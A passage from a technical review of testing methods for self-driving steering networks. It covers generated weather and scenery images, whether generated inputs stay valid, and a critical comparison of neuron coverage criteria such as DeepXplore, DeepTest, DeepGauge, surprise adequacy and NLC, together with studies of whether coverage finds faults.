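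Inpainting changes the background but leaves the road as the simulator drew it, even in a night scene, so it mainly tests whether the background distracts the network. Instruction editing can also darken the asphalt and fade the lane lines. A low failure count with inpainting therefore shows that a network copes with new scenery, but not that it could follow the road at night. DAVE-2 failed 12 times with inpainting and 107 times with instruction editing, which would fit a network that mostly ignores the background and depends on how the road looks. The vision transformer's counts were much closer, at 33 and 49.

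Baresi and colleagues also tried the method on InterFuser, which drives in city traffic using three cameras and a laser scanner. In ten scenarios in the CARLA simulator, InterFuser had no collisions or traffic offences with the original images, but it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles with the generated scenery. For this test, the validator also checked that pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights kept their shape. However, the CycleGAN redraws the whole image, so a traffic light can keep its shape while its red lamp fades or changes colour. Someone should check whether the lights still looked red before counting the 25 offences as faults in InterFuser.

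### Invalid pictures among the failures

For the human check of the road shapes, Baresi and colleagues picked pairs at random, regardless of whether a car had crashed. An experiment with another tool suggests that random sampling can make a set of failures look more trustworthy than it is. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models and a diffusion model to make test images for classifiers and driving systems. People judged 99.7 per cent of a random sample of 300 classification images valid, but only 82.7 per cent of the images that the tested classifier got wrong. An image that no longer shows the right object is likely to produce a "wrong" answer, so invalid images are more common among the failures. The 6 per cent figure for wrongly accepted road images may likewise be an underestimate for the 600 driving failures.

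Realism ratings don't solve this problem, because an unrealistic picture can still be a fair test. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if someone who knows the subject can confidently label it, so a crudely edited picture of a dog can still be valid. They tested five generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, on three image-classification tasks, with two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. The validators accepted 84 per cent of the images and matched the human judgements 78 per cent of the time.

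Both validators, like DeepRoad's, look for images unlike the training data. They struggled with complex pictures and with simple ones that looked new but that people could still recognize. The second weakness is a particular problem for weather tests, which are meant to show the network something new. A check on the shape of the road suits steering better because it ignores the weather.

Riccio and Tonella also found that a valid image does not always keep its original label. A generated road can be clear but bend more sharply than the seed image's road, so a tester has to check both that the image shows a road and that the original steering angle still fits it.

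Newer generators do well on realism. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), which describes a benchmark of rare driving situations, people rated 250 synthetic images and 75 real ones without knowing which were synthetic. For 91.2 per cent of the synthetic images, the median rating was at least 4 out of 5 for both realism and physical plausibility. The synthetic images still scored modestly below the real ones, and the researchers had removed images that failed their review before the rating.

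A generated image may be a poor substitute for a real one even if it looks realistic and produces the right steering angle. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real street images with versions of the same scenes from ten diffusion-based generators. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift a steering network's output by a set amount. The changed pixels show which parts of the image the angle depended on. For example, the angle might depend on the lane lines in the real image but on a patch of sky in the generated one.

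Agreement between the outputs was at most weakly related to agreement between these maps. A network can therefore steer correctly on a generated picture for reasons that would not carry over to the road. It would still pass a metamorphic test, so a network that steers correctly in generated snow may fail in real snow.

### Generating the whole drive

Some researchers generate video instead of altering recorded or simulated frames. *X-Scene* (2025) reviews world models, networks that predict what the camera will see next, and notes their use in closed-loop simulation. Because a world model builds each new frame on the earlier ones, the rain it generates should flicker less than DeepRoad's. *X-Scene* itself generates a 3D layout of the scene and matching images for several cameras, so a building seen by two cameras has the same shape in both.

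Baresi and colleagues argue that world models are better for producing training data than for testing. A world model learns how cars move from recorded drives, which contain few or no crashes. If the steering network drives the car off the road, the world model has little or no relevant data for predicting what happens next, so it may show a crash that would not have occurred or miss one that would. Their method avoids this problem because the simulator calculates the car's movement and the generative model only changes the image.

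Other tools also generate the road or the traffic and use a simulator to render the images. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes RADE, which generates the paths of surrounding vehicles at a chosen level of risk, and DiffRoad, which uses a diffusion model to generate roads in the standard OpenDrive file format. An OpenDrive file specifies the road's geometry, so the tester knows exactly where the lane is and doesn't need a second network to find it in an image.

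## Neuron coverage and how it guides the search

DeepTest's seven simple filters, at ten settings each, turn one seed image into 70 altered images. Applying two filters in a row gives 4,900, and three gives 343,000. A tool cannot try them all, so it needs a rule for choosing which to keep. DeepXplore and DeepTest both favour images that activate neurons no earlier test has activated, and measure progress by neuron coverage.

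### The analogy with code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that at least one test executes. If no test executes a line, an error in that line will go unnoticed. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a space-engineering standard that requires tests to execute every statement in software classified at either of two critical levels.

Code coverage can't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the software runs the same code for every image. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues ran ten random images through each of their three driving networks. The images executed 100 per cent of the Python code but activated only 2.5 to 3.9 per cent of the neurons.

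To explain why that matters, they describe a program with a bug that only the input value 0xdeadbeef triggers. Random tests will almost never include that value. Their comparable example is a neural network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network might mistake a face for a car only when both neurons respond strongly, as they would to a picture of a clown.

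However, neuron coverage would not catch this error, because it records whether each neuron has activated but not which neurons activated together. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so those two pictures cover both neurons and leave the clown untested.

### Calculating neuron coverage

Let $N$ be the network's neurons, $T$ the test images, $out(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for image $x$, and $t$ the threshold. Then

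$$NC(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ out(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

*DeepXplore* prints this formula with "for all" (∀) instead of "there exists" (∃). That must be a mistake, because the paper's text defines a neuron as covered if its output exceeds the threshold for at least one input. With "for all", adding an image could never raise coverage and might lower it.

Outputs in different layers can have very different ranges, so Pei and colleagues rescale them. For each image, they take the smallest and largest outputs in a layer and compute

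$$out'=\frac{out-\min(out)}{\max(out)-\min(out)}$$

Tian and colleagues also scale by layer and use a threshold of 0.2. The table applies this to a layer of three neurons.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Above 0.2 after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, original outputs | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | |
| Image 1, scaled | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | C |
| Image 2, original outputs | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Image 2, scaled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A and C |

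Image 1 alone covers one of the three neurons, and the two images together cover two. Without scaling, the two images would cover all three, because B's output of 0.4 on image 1 is above the 0.2 threshold.

Scaling turns the largest output in a layer into 1, so the neuron that produced it always counts as activated, even if the whole layer barely responds. Scaling also hides a proportional drop across a layer's outputs. If fog cut the outputs for image 1 to a tenth, they would be 0.01, 0.04 and 0.2, which still scale to 0, 0.16 and 1, so coverage would not change. Ma and colleagues object that the same scaled value can stand for different strengths of response on different images. They also point out that a single threshold can't suit every neuron, because some always have small outputs.

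Tian and colleagues average each convolutional neuron's response map, and whether this happens before or after scaling can change which neurons pass the coverage threshold. Suppose a layer has two maps with nine positions each. One has a single response of 2 and eight zeros, and the other has 0.1 everywhere. Averaging first gives 0.22 and 0.1, which scale to 1 and 0, so only the first neuron passes a threshold of 0.2. MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks*, a MATLAB tool based on DeepXplore, scales first, which gives averages of 0.11 and 0.05, so neither neuron passes.

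Other software skips the scaling. *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, from the deep-learning library MindSpore, compares the averaged outputs directly with the threshold. Two tools can therefore report different coverage for the same network and images.

Tian and colleagues "unroll" recurrent layers such as Chauffeur's LSTM. They treat each layer as a chain of copies, one per frame, and count the neurons in each copy separately, so a layer of five neurons that reads 100 frames would count as 500 neurons.

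### DeepTest's greedy search

Tian and colleagues assume that a network behaves similarly on inputs with similar neuron coverage, so they look for images that increase coverage. Their search starts with a stack of all the seed images.

1. Take the top image off the stack. If the stack is empty, stop.
2. Clear the queue of promising filters and set the count of failed tries to zero.
3. Take the next filter from the queue, or pick one at random if the queue is empty. Choose its setting at random.
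4. Pick another filter and its setting at random.
5. Apply both filters to the image.
6. Run the network on the result. If coverage has risen, add both filters to the queue, update the coverage record, save the new image as a test and put it on top of the stack.
7. If coverage has not risen, add one to the count of failed tries.
8. Go back to step 3 until the count reaches its limit, then go back to step 1.

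The search is greedy because it keeps any image that adds coverage and never undoes that choice. It uses the queue to reapply successful filters to the same image with new random settings.

Since each new image goes on top of the stack, the search works on it next and adds more filters. An image four rounds from its seed has been through eight filters, and the algorithm does not check that it still shows a road. It also does not use the steering angle. Tian and colleagues apply their metamorphic relation to the images afterwards, whereas DeepXplore searches for disagreements and newly activated neurons at the same time.

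### How much coverage the search adds

Tian and colleagues started with 100 seed images. For the unguided tests, they applied each of the seven filters separately at ten settings, which made 7,000 images. The guided search produced 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo.

| Network | Neurons | Seed images | Unguided tests | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur's CNN | 1,427 | 46% | 75% | 88% |
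| Epoch | 2,500 | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first CNN | 1,625 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second CNN | 3,801 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third CNN | 13,473 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided tests reached higher coverage with far fewer images, but these counts leave out the images that the search tried and rejected. In the printed algorithm, a success does not reset the count of failures, so the search keeps working on each image in the stack until it reaches the failure limit. For Chauffeur, the search went through 354 images (100 seeds and 254 new ones). With a limit of 20 failures per image, it would have rejected 7,080 others, about as many as the whole unguided set.

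The guided search also combined filters, while the unguided tests used one at a time. Some of the extra coverage may therefore come from stronger alterations rather than from the guidance. A fairer comparison would apply random combinations of filters without checking coverage, with the same number of network runs as the guided search.

Neuron coverage also provided little guidance for the search in Rambo's third CNN, which holds 71 per cent of the model's neurons. The seed images had already activated 97 per cent of that CNN's neurons, so coverage had almost no room to rise.

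Rotating an image raised the number of active neurons in Chauffeur's CNN by a median of 134 per cent, but none of the seven filters raised the number in its LSTM by more than 0.4 per cent. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's memory of earlier frames, and they leave the LSTM out of their guided results.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues compared their generated images with equal numbers of random test images and adversarial images. On average, the generated images activated 34.4 per cent more neurons than the random images and 33.2 per cent more than the adversarial images. Some advantage is unsurprising, because only DeepXplore's search is designed to activate new neurons.

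DeepXplore reached 100 per cent neuron coverage of the driving networks in 10 to 12 seconds, starting from 12 seed images. This figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. The tool's default threshold is also low, at 0. Because ReLU never gives a negative output, the average of a response map is above 0 as soon as one position responds.

Raising the threshold can greatly reduce measured coverage. Tian and colleagues measured 46 per cent coverage for Chauffeur's CNN with 100 seed images and a threshold of 0.2. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) measured 22 per cent for Chauffeur as a whole with 5,614 test images and a threshold of 0.5.

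### DeepGauge and the range of each neuron

Researchers have proposed many replacements for neuron coverage. *Themis* (2024), which describes a later testing tool, lists criteria based on combinations of neurons in a layer, relationships between adjacent layers, and paths through the network.

Ma and colleagues replaced the common threshold with a separate range for each neuron. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, $low_n$ and $high_n$. Several criteria follow from these:

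- **k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and measures the share of all sections that the tests reach.
- **Neuron boundary coverage** counts how many neurons go above their highest training output and how many go below their lowest, then divides the total by $2|N|$.
- **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the neurons that go above their highest training output and divides by $|N|$.

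Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and four test images produce 0.3, 0.4, 1.7 and 2.6. With $k$ = 4, the tests reach only the lowest and highest sections, so multisection coverage is 50 per cent. The output of 2.6 passes the upper boundary but nothing passes the lower one, so boundary coverage is also 50 per cent. Strong activation coverage, which counts only the upper boundary, is 100 per cent. Because the range is fixed in advance, uniform dimming now shows up as a move into lower sections.

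Ma and colleagues also look at the $k$ most active neurons in each layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that belong to this group for at least one image. Top-k patterns are the different combinations of these neurons across the layers, and counting them comes closer to addressing the problem of the clown. On large networks, though, almost every image has its own pattern, so the count mostly reflects the number of images. With $k$ = 1, 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 patterns in the image classifier VGG-19.

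### Conditions that change a decision

Aircraft software has to meet a stricter standard called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use this example:

$$(a>3\ \text{or}\ b=0)\ \text{and}\ c\neq4$$

If $b$ is not 0 and $c$ is not 4, changing $a$ from 2 to 5 changes the outcome from false to true. That pair of tests covers the condition on $a$, and the other two conditions need similar pairs.

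In the neural-network version of these criteria, a neuron is the decision and the neurons in the layer before it are the conditions. A ReLU neuron is "off" if its sum is negative and "on" otherwise. The criteria compare the network's responses to two inputs.

| Criterion | Earlier layer | Neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | One neuron switches on or off and the others do not | Switches on or off |
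| Value-sign | Outputs change but no neuron switches | Switches on or off |
| Sign-value | One neuron switches on or off and the others do not | Changes greatly without switching |
| Value-value | Outputs change but no neuron switches | Changes greatly without switching |

In a small network from the paper, changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) lowers one neuron's sum from 0.4 to −1, which switches it off, while the other two neurons in its layer do not switch. A neuron in the next layer drops from 0.8 to −14 and also switches off, so the two inputs cover that pair of neurons under the sign-sign criterion.

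Unlike neuron coverage, sign-sign coverage accounts for how neurons affect one another. It is also stricter. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because a neuron that switches between two inputs must be active for one of them. The reverse is not true, because a few images can activate every neuron without isolating the effect of any.

The sign-sign criterion takes a lot of computation because there are so many pairs of neurons to cover. Two adjacent layers with 100 and 50 neurons have 5,000 pairs, and each pair needs two suitable inputs. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, found the criterion computationally infeasible on large modern networks and left it out of their comparison.

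### Surprise adequacy

Counting neurons gives little information about whether any one image is a useful test. Kim and colleagues instead measure how much the network's response to an image differs from its responses to the training data. They call this measure surprise adequacy, and argue that a good test should be surprising, but not too surprising.

The outputs of the neurons in a chosen layer form the image's activation trace, $\alpha(x)$. The likelihood-based version estimates how common similar traces were among the training images $x_i$:

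$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|T_{train}|}\sum_i K(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i))\qquad\qquad LSA(x)=-\log\hat f(x)$$

The function $K$ is large when two traces are close together and small when they are far apart. A density of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.69, and a density of 0.01 gives 4.6.

A distance-based version is designed for classifiers. It divides the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class by the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace of another class. Steering has no classes, so Kim and colleagues used only the likelihood version for the steering networks.

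"Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy" scores a set of images by dividing the range from 0 to an upper bound $U$ into $n$ equal intervals. Surprise coverage is the share of intervals that contain at least one image's score. The paper tests this measure on DAVE-2 with 1,000 intervals, first using recorded images and then adding three batches of 700 images from DeepXplore. Each row of the table includes the images in the rows above it.

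| Images | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,614 recorded images | 79.55% | 33.53% | 0.51% | 1.03% | 30% |
| Plus one dark rectangle | 80.26% | 35.15% | 5.29% | 10.58% | 42% |
| Plus many small rectangles | 80.45% | 35.91% | 5.32% | 10.64% | 42% |
| Plus lighting changes | 83.14% | 37.94% | 6.60% | 13.21% | 76% |

The altered images raised surprise coverage from 30 to 76 per cent, but raised neuron coverage by less than four percentage points. Boundary coverage is half of strong activation coverage in every row, so no neuron went below its lowest training output. The likely reason is ReLU, which never outputs a negative value. A neuron that output zero at least once in training can't go any lower, so it can't meet the lower half of the boundary criterion.

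Surprise coverage depends on the upper bound, which Kim and colleagues set by hand at 150 for DAVE-2 and 5 for Chauffeur. Without a bound, an irrelevant picture could add coverage just by being strange. They also found that DeepTest's more surprising images for Chauffeur tended to be harder for a person to make out, so some images that raise surprise coverage may not be valid inputs.

Steering networks have no classes, which causes a further problem. For a classifier, Kim and colleagues compare an image only with training images of the class the network chose, but for a steering network they compare it with the whole training set. If an altered image of a left bend produced the trace of an ordinary right bend, the network would steer the wrong way and the image would still have a low surprise score.

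### NLC and whole layers

Yuan and colleagues argue that coverage should be measured over a whole layer instead of by counting neurons, because the neurons in a layer work together. A neuron below the threshold can also still affect the result, unlike a line of code that never runs. Their criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's outputs vary and needs no threshold, sections or upper bound.

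For each layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, NLC uses the covariances $\varsigma_{ij}$, which are positive when neurons $i$ and $j$ rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The score adds up their absolute values:

$$NLC=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j}|\varsigma_{ij}|$$

Suppose two neurons produce the outputs (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) on four images. Each neuron has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the neurons instead produce (0, 0) on two images and (2, 2) on the other two, both variances and the covariance are 1, so the score is 1.0.

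The set with only two distinct responses scores twice as high as the one with four, although Yuan and colleagues interpret a higher score as greater diversity. They report that NLC ranks test sets better than earlier criteria on networks that classify or generate images and text, but the formula can still steer a search away from new combinations. If a search keeps only images that raise NLC and already has (0, 0) and (2, 2), it would reject an image that produces (0, 2), because adding it lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.67.

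## Whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults

NLC and the older criteria are all based on the assumption that a set of tests with a higher score is better. "Better" could mean that the images make the network behave in more varied ways, that they expose more faults, or that testing and retraining with them makes the network more robust. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because varied images may expose no faults, and many failures may all come from the same weakness.

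### DeepTest's correlations

Tian and colleagues first checked whether neuron coverage is related to steering. For each image, they recorded the share of neurons it activated and the steering angle the network predicted. They calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of the images by coverage with their ranking by angle. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly opposite and near 0 if there is no steady trend. They also compared coverage between left and right turns.

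| Network | Correlation with angle | Difference between left and right |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | −0.10 | Negligible |
| Chauffeur's CNN alone | 0.28 | Negligible |
| Chauffeur's LSTM alone | −0.10 | Negligible |
| Rambo | −0.11 | Negligible |
| Rambo's first CNN alone | −0.19 | Large |
| Rambo's second CNN alone | 0.10 | Not significant |
| Rambo's third CNN alone | −0.11 | Not significant |
| Epoch | 0.78 | Small |

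All the correlations are statistically significant, but with enough images even a very weak correlation is significant. The ranking by coverage accounts for about 61 per cent of the variation in the ranking by steering angle for Epoch, but only about 1 per cent for Chauffeur and Rambo, so coverage clearly varies with steering angle in only one of the three networks.

Epoch's two results are also hard to reconcile. Left angles are positive in DeepTest's table, so a correlation of 0.78 should mean that left turns activate more neurons, but the comparison of directions found that they activate fewer. One of the two calculations may have used the opposite sign, or the correlation may use only the size of the angle.

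Tian and colleagues conclude that different outputs activate different neurons. The correlations can't show this, because they use only the number of active neurons. Two images could each activate 300 neurons and have none in common.

A second experiment does compare the neurons themselves. Tian and colleagues altered 1,000 images with each of the seven simple filters. For each pair of filters, they calculated the share of neurons activated by either altered image that only one of them activated. The median share was as low as 0.002 for Chauffeur's LSTM and as high as 0.67 elsewhere. Different filters therefore activate different neurons in most of these networks, which supports the claim that varied inputs raise coverage but is not evidence about faults.

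### A guided search with no random search beside it

DeepTest's guided search produced 1,339 images, and 820 of them violated the metamorphic relation at the main tolerance ($\lambda$ = 5). The last column shows how many of those violations Tian and colleagues later judged to be safe steering.

| Network | Guided images | Violations | Share | Judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 254 | 89 | 35% | 3 |
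| Epoch | 221 | 65 | 29% | 0 |
| Rambo | 864 | 666 | 77% | 43 |
| **Total** | **1,339** | **820** | **61%** | **46** |

A failure rate of 61 per cent is high, but DeepTest does not compare it with a random search of the same size. Stacking the same number of filters at random might have caused just as many violations.

The violations from the guided search are also less reliable. Tian and colleagues dismissed 5.6 per cent of them as false positives, compared with 1.5 per cent of the violations from single filters, rain and fog.

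Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits with and without its neuron-coverage term. With the term, the images were more varied, but the search found fewer disagreements between the networks. In one run the number fell 11 per cent, from 871 to 776. They measured variety by adding up the differences between pixel values, which is a poor guide to whether two images expose different faults. Doubling a change in brightness doubles this total, even if the network fails for the same reason both times.

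### Building coverage into an attack

An attack that fools a network may also activate new neurons, so researchers can easily credit coverage with failures that the attack would have found anyway. Li, Ma and colleagues raised this problem in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short study of classifiers. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) summarises that study as finding that, on two datasets, searching for adversarial inputs may have contributed more to exposing errors than coverage did.

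Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, separated the two by adding coverage to existing attacks in varying amounts. They started with PGD and CW, two standard methods that use gradients to find small pixel changes that fool a network. To each they added a penalty for uneven activity:

$$\lambda\sum_l\mathrm{KL}\big(out_l(x+\delta)\,\|\,U\big)$$

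Here $x$ is the seed image, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, $out_l$ describes how layer $l$ divides its activity among its neurons, and $U$ is an equal division. The KL term is 0.45 if four neurons produce 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of a layer's output, and 0 if each produces 25 per cent. A larger $\lambda$ therefore gives more weight in the attack to activating the less active neurons.

They applied this to six classifiers and two steering networks, both of them versions of DAVE-2 that Pei and colleagues had used. They made 2,095 sets of 100 images and measured each set's coverage at four thresholds. The average share of images that fooled the networks fell from 65 per cent with no penalty to 53 per cent with a penalty weight of $\lambda$ = 1 and 35 per cent at $\lambda$ = 100,000.

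They also calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the attack's success, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two were strong and positive, both from the same digit classifier. Thirty-three were negative.

The correlations for the steering networks were mostly weak. For the first DAVE-2 network, they ranged from −0.27 to 0.02 with CW and from −0.45 to 0.30 with PGD. For the second, they ranged from −0.10 to 0 with PGD. CW gave no correlation for the second network, probably because the attack's success rate never varied.

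This is good evidence against using coverage as a goal during an attack, but it doesn't prove that images with high coverage are poor tests, because adding any second goal to an attack usually makes it worse at the first. The penalty also didn't always raise coverage as intended. On the first DAVE-2 network, it reduced coverage by an average of 6 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 16 per cent at 0.75.

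The definition of success is also crude for steering. Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the range of angles into 25 two-degree classes. If the classes start at −25 degrees, a change from 0.9 to 1.1 degrees moves the prediction into a new class, but a larger change from 1.1 to 2.9 degrees does not.

### White roads and too many eights

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how natural the altered images looked. One of their measures, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from the altered and original images. A larger distance means the altered images look less like the originals. The correlation between coverage and this distance depended on the attack. At a threshold of 0.2, it was 0.97 for the first steering network and 0.78 for the second with PGD, and −0.22 and 0.50 with CW.

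They then ran the published DeepXplore and DeepTest software on digits and driving scenes. Many of the images it produced from road scenes were completely white, so no person could choose a steering angle from them, but each kept its seed image's steering label.

DeepTest's search can easily produce an all-white image. Its strongest brightness setting adds 100 to every pixel, so three additions bring even a black pixel to the maximum of 255. The search keeps the white image if it activates a new neuron. If the seed image showed a sharp bend, the network will probably also violate the metamorphic relation, and the tool will count a fault that nobody could correct.

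Raising coverage can also reduce the variety of a network's outputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 300 handwritten digits, 30 of each, and altered them to increase coverage by about 40 per cent. The network then classified 45 per cent of them as an 8, the digit that tends to activate the most neurons. A similar bias could occur in steering networks such as Epoch, whose coverage rises with its steering angle. A search for more coverage might therefore favour images that make Epoch steer in one direction.

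### Keeping the number of images fixed

Adding images to a test set cannot lower its coverage, so a larger set tends to score higher whether or not its images are good tests. Yan and colleagues point out that the experiments introducing DeepGauge and surprise adequacy compared a set of ordinary images with a larger set made by adding adversarial images to it.

A set of 5,000 handwritten digits had a k-multisection coverage of 61.5 per cent. Adding 5,000 adversarial digits raised it to 65.9 per cent, but adding 5,000 ordinary digits instead raised it to 68.8 per cent. The increase with adversarial digits therefore reflects only the larger number of images.

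In their main experiment, they made 500 test sets of 800 inputs for each case. The share of inputs that caused errors varied between 0 and 70 per cent, and they calculated its correlation with coverage. They tested eight classifiers and two steering networks, DAVE-orig and DAVE-dropout. For the steering networks, they altered the images with DeepXplore's patches and lighting changes.

| Network | Change | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Boundary | Surprise coverage |
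|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | Patch | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| DAVE-orig | Lighting | −0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DAVE-dropout | Patch | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| DAVE-dropout | Lighting | 0.80 | 0.08 | −0.65 | 0.89 |

Yan and colleagues note that the correlations are stronger for steering networks than for classifiers, and suggest this is because steering errors vary in degree. But the sign of the correlation matters to a tester as much as its strength, and it can differ between networks. With lighting changes, test sets with higher neuron coverage contained far fewer errors on DAVE-orig and far more on DAVE-dropout. A tester who doesn't already know which kind of network they have can't tell whether to look for higher or lower coverage.

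Surprise coverage has a positive correlation in all four rows, and it also did well on most of the classifiers. But the experiment's design favours it. The inputs that caused no errors were all unaltered, while many of those that caused errors were altered, so a measure that only detected altered images would have a high correlation with errors. A fairer test would include altered images that the network handles correctly.

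Yan and colleagues also set the upper bound for surprise at the highest value among the test inputs, so even irrelevant pictures counted. When they lowered the bound for one image classifier, the correlation fell steadily.

The steering networks may also be inaccurate. Yan and colleagues report accuracies of 90.33 and 91.82 per cent, calculated as 1 − MSE. On Du and colleagues' scale, a program that always steers straight ahead would score about 95.7 per cent, so both networks steer worse than that program unless Yan and colleagues used a different scale.

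### Coverage as a measure of variety

Yan and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about neuron coverage than most critics because they also looked at the variety of inputs. They kept the number of inputs and the share of errors fixed and varied how many classes the images came from. On six image classifiers, neuron coverage always correlated positively with the number of classes (0.65 to 1.00), though each correlation was based on only ten median values. Boundary coverage and surprise coverage did not rise consistently with the number of classes.

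Neuron coverage may be a poor guide to errors in a varied set of images because, if the ordinary images already cover every class, they have probably activated most of the neurons that the failing images would activate. When Yan and colleagues used images from only a tenth of the classes, neuron coverage rose with the share of errors, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.96. For example, an altered 3 that the network mistakes for an 8 can activate neurons that ordinary 3s do not.

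Yan and colleagues suggest starting a coverage-guided search from a narrow set of seed images. For a steering network, a tester might use only gentle left bends, so that an altered image with the activation pattern of a right bend would add coverage. Nobody has shown that this works for steering, because DAVE-2 has no classes and they could not run this part of the study on it.

### Coverage and robustness

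Even if coverage doesn't identify failures well, images that increase it might still help make a network more robust. The available evidence is mostly negative and comes from classifiers. The title of a 2019 study by Dong, Zhang and colleagues states its finding: *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended another group's study, using nine classifiers and four datasets. They generated images with DeepHunter, a fuzzing tool that uses coverage to choose which images to keep. They then retrained networks separately on the images that had raised coverage and on those that had not.

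Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the networks, although the first group should have produced better ones if coverage picked out the most useful images. They judged quality mainly by how the networks handled adversarial images. When they alternated between generating images and retraining, quality did not rise steadily with coverage. These tests could have missed a small benefit, and handling adversarial images well does not mean that a network will handle fog well.

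Gradient-based attacks found more failures than DeepHunter did, but training on the failures from one method did not repair those from the other. The earlier study attributed this to DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images, since the gradient attacks only adjust pixel values. However, when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to adjusting pixel values, training on the gradient attacks' failures still did not repair the failures DeepHunter found. Coverage-guided tools may therefore find failures that gradient attacks miss, even though they find fewer failures overall.

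### The dispute over NLC

Many of these results concern older criteria, and newer ones might work better. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists some of these, such as neuron path coverage and critical neuron coverage. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines the same question for language models.

Yuan and colleagues gave some of the best evidence for a newer criterion, NLC, when they introduced it. They made adversarial-style changes to 1,000 images, keeping only changes that left the network's answer the same. They argued that this set should score lower than the 10,000 ordinary test images because it is smaller and exposes no errors. Only NLC scored it lower. The other criteria scored it higher, which suggests that they were responding to the alterations rather than to errors.

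In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute both NLC's formula and this evidence. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, earlier helped design surprise adequacy, a rival measure.

Their main objection to the formula is that adding a test can lower the score, even though the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues' software avoids this by ignoring any image that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order in which the images are processed. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two images, and 5 and −5 on two others. If 5 and −5 come first, the software keeps all four images and gets a variance of 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, it rejects the other two and the variance stays at 100.

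Kim and colleagues measured how much the order of test images affects the coverage score by shuffling the same images 20 times for each of three classifiers on two datasets. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.8 to 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and 7.5 to 10.4 per cent on the larger ImageNet photographs. Testers comparing two versions of a network can avoid this effect by keeping the order fixed, but a small difference in score between two sets of images could be due to order alone.

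NLC also adds up the scores of all layers without putting them on a common scale. In every case Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total. The last layer of a steering network is usually a single neuron that outputs the angle, so its NLC score is the variance of the predicted angles and depends on the unit used. If the angles have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the layer contributes 25 when the network outputs degrees but less than 0.01 when it outputs radians.

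Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures how much space the outputs fill. This would correct the ranking in the earlier two-neuron example, where the set with four distinct responses would score 1 and the set with only two would score 0. But the determinant takes longer to compute and doesn't solve the problem of falling scores. It is also zero for any layer with more neurons than there are test images, which would make it useless for many layers.

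### What counts as finding more faults

Kim and colleagues also reject the ranking that Yuan and colleagues took as correct. Even if a small alteration doesn't change the network's answer, it may bring the image close to the point where the answer would change. Such images could be the first to fail after engineers retrain the network.

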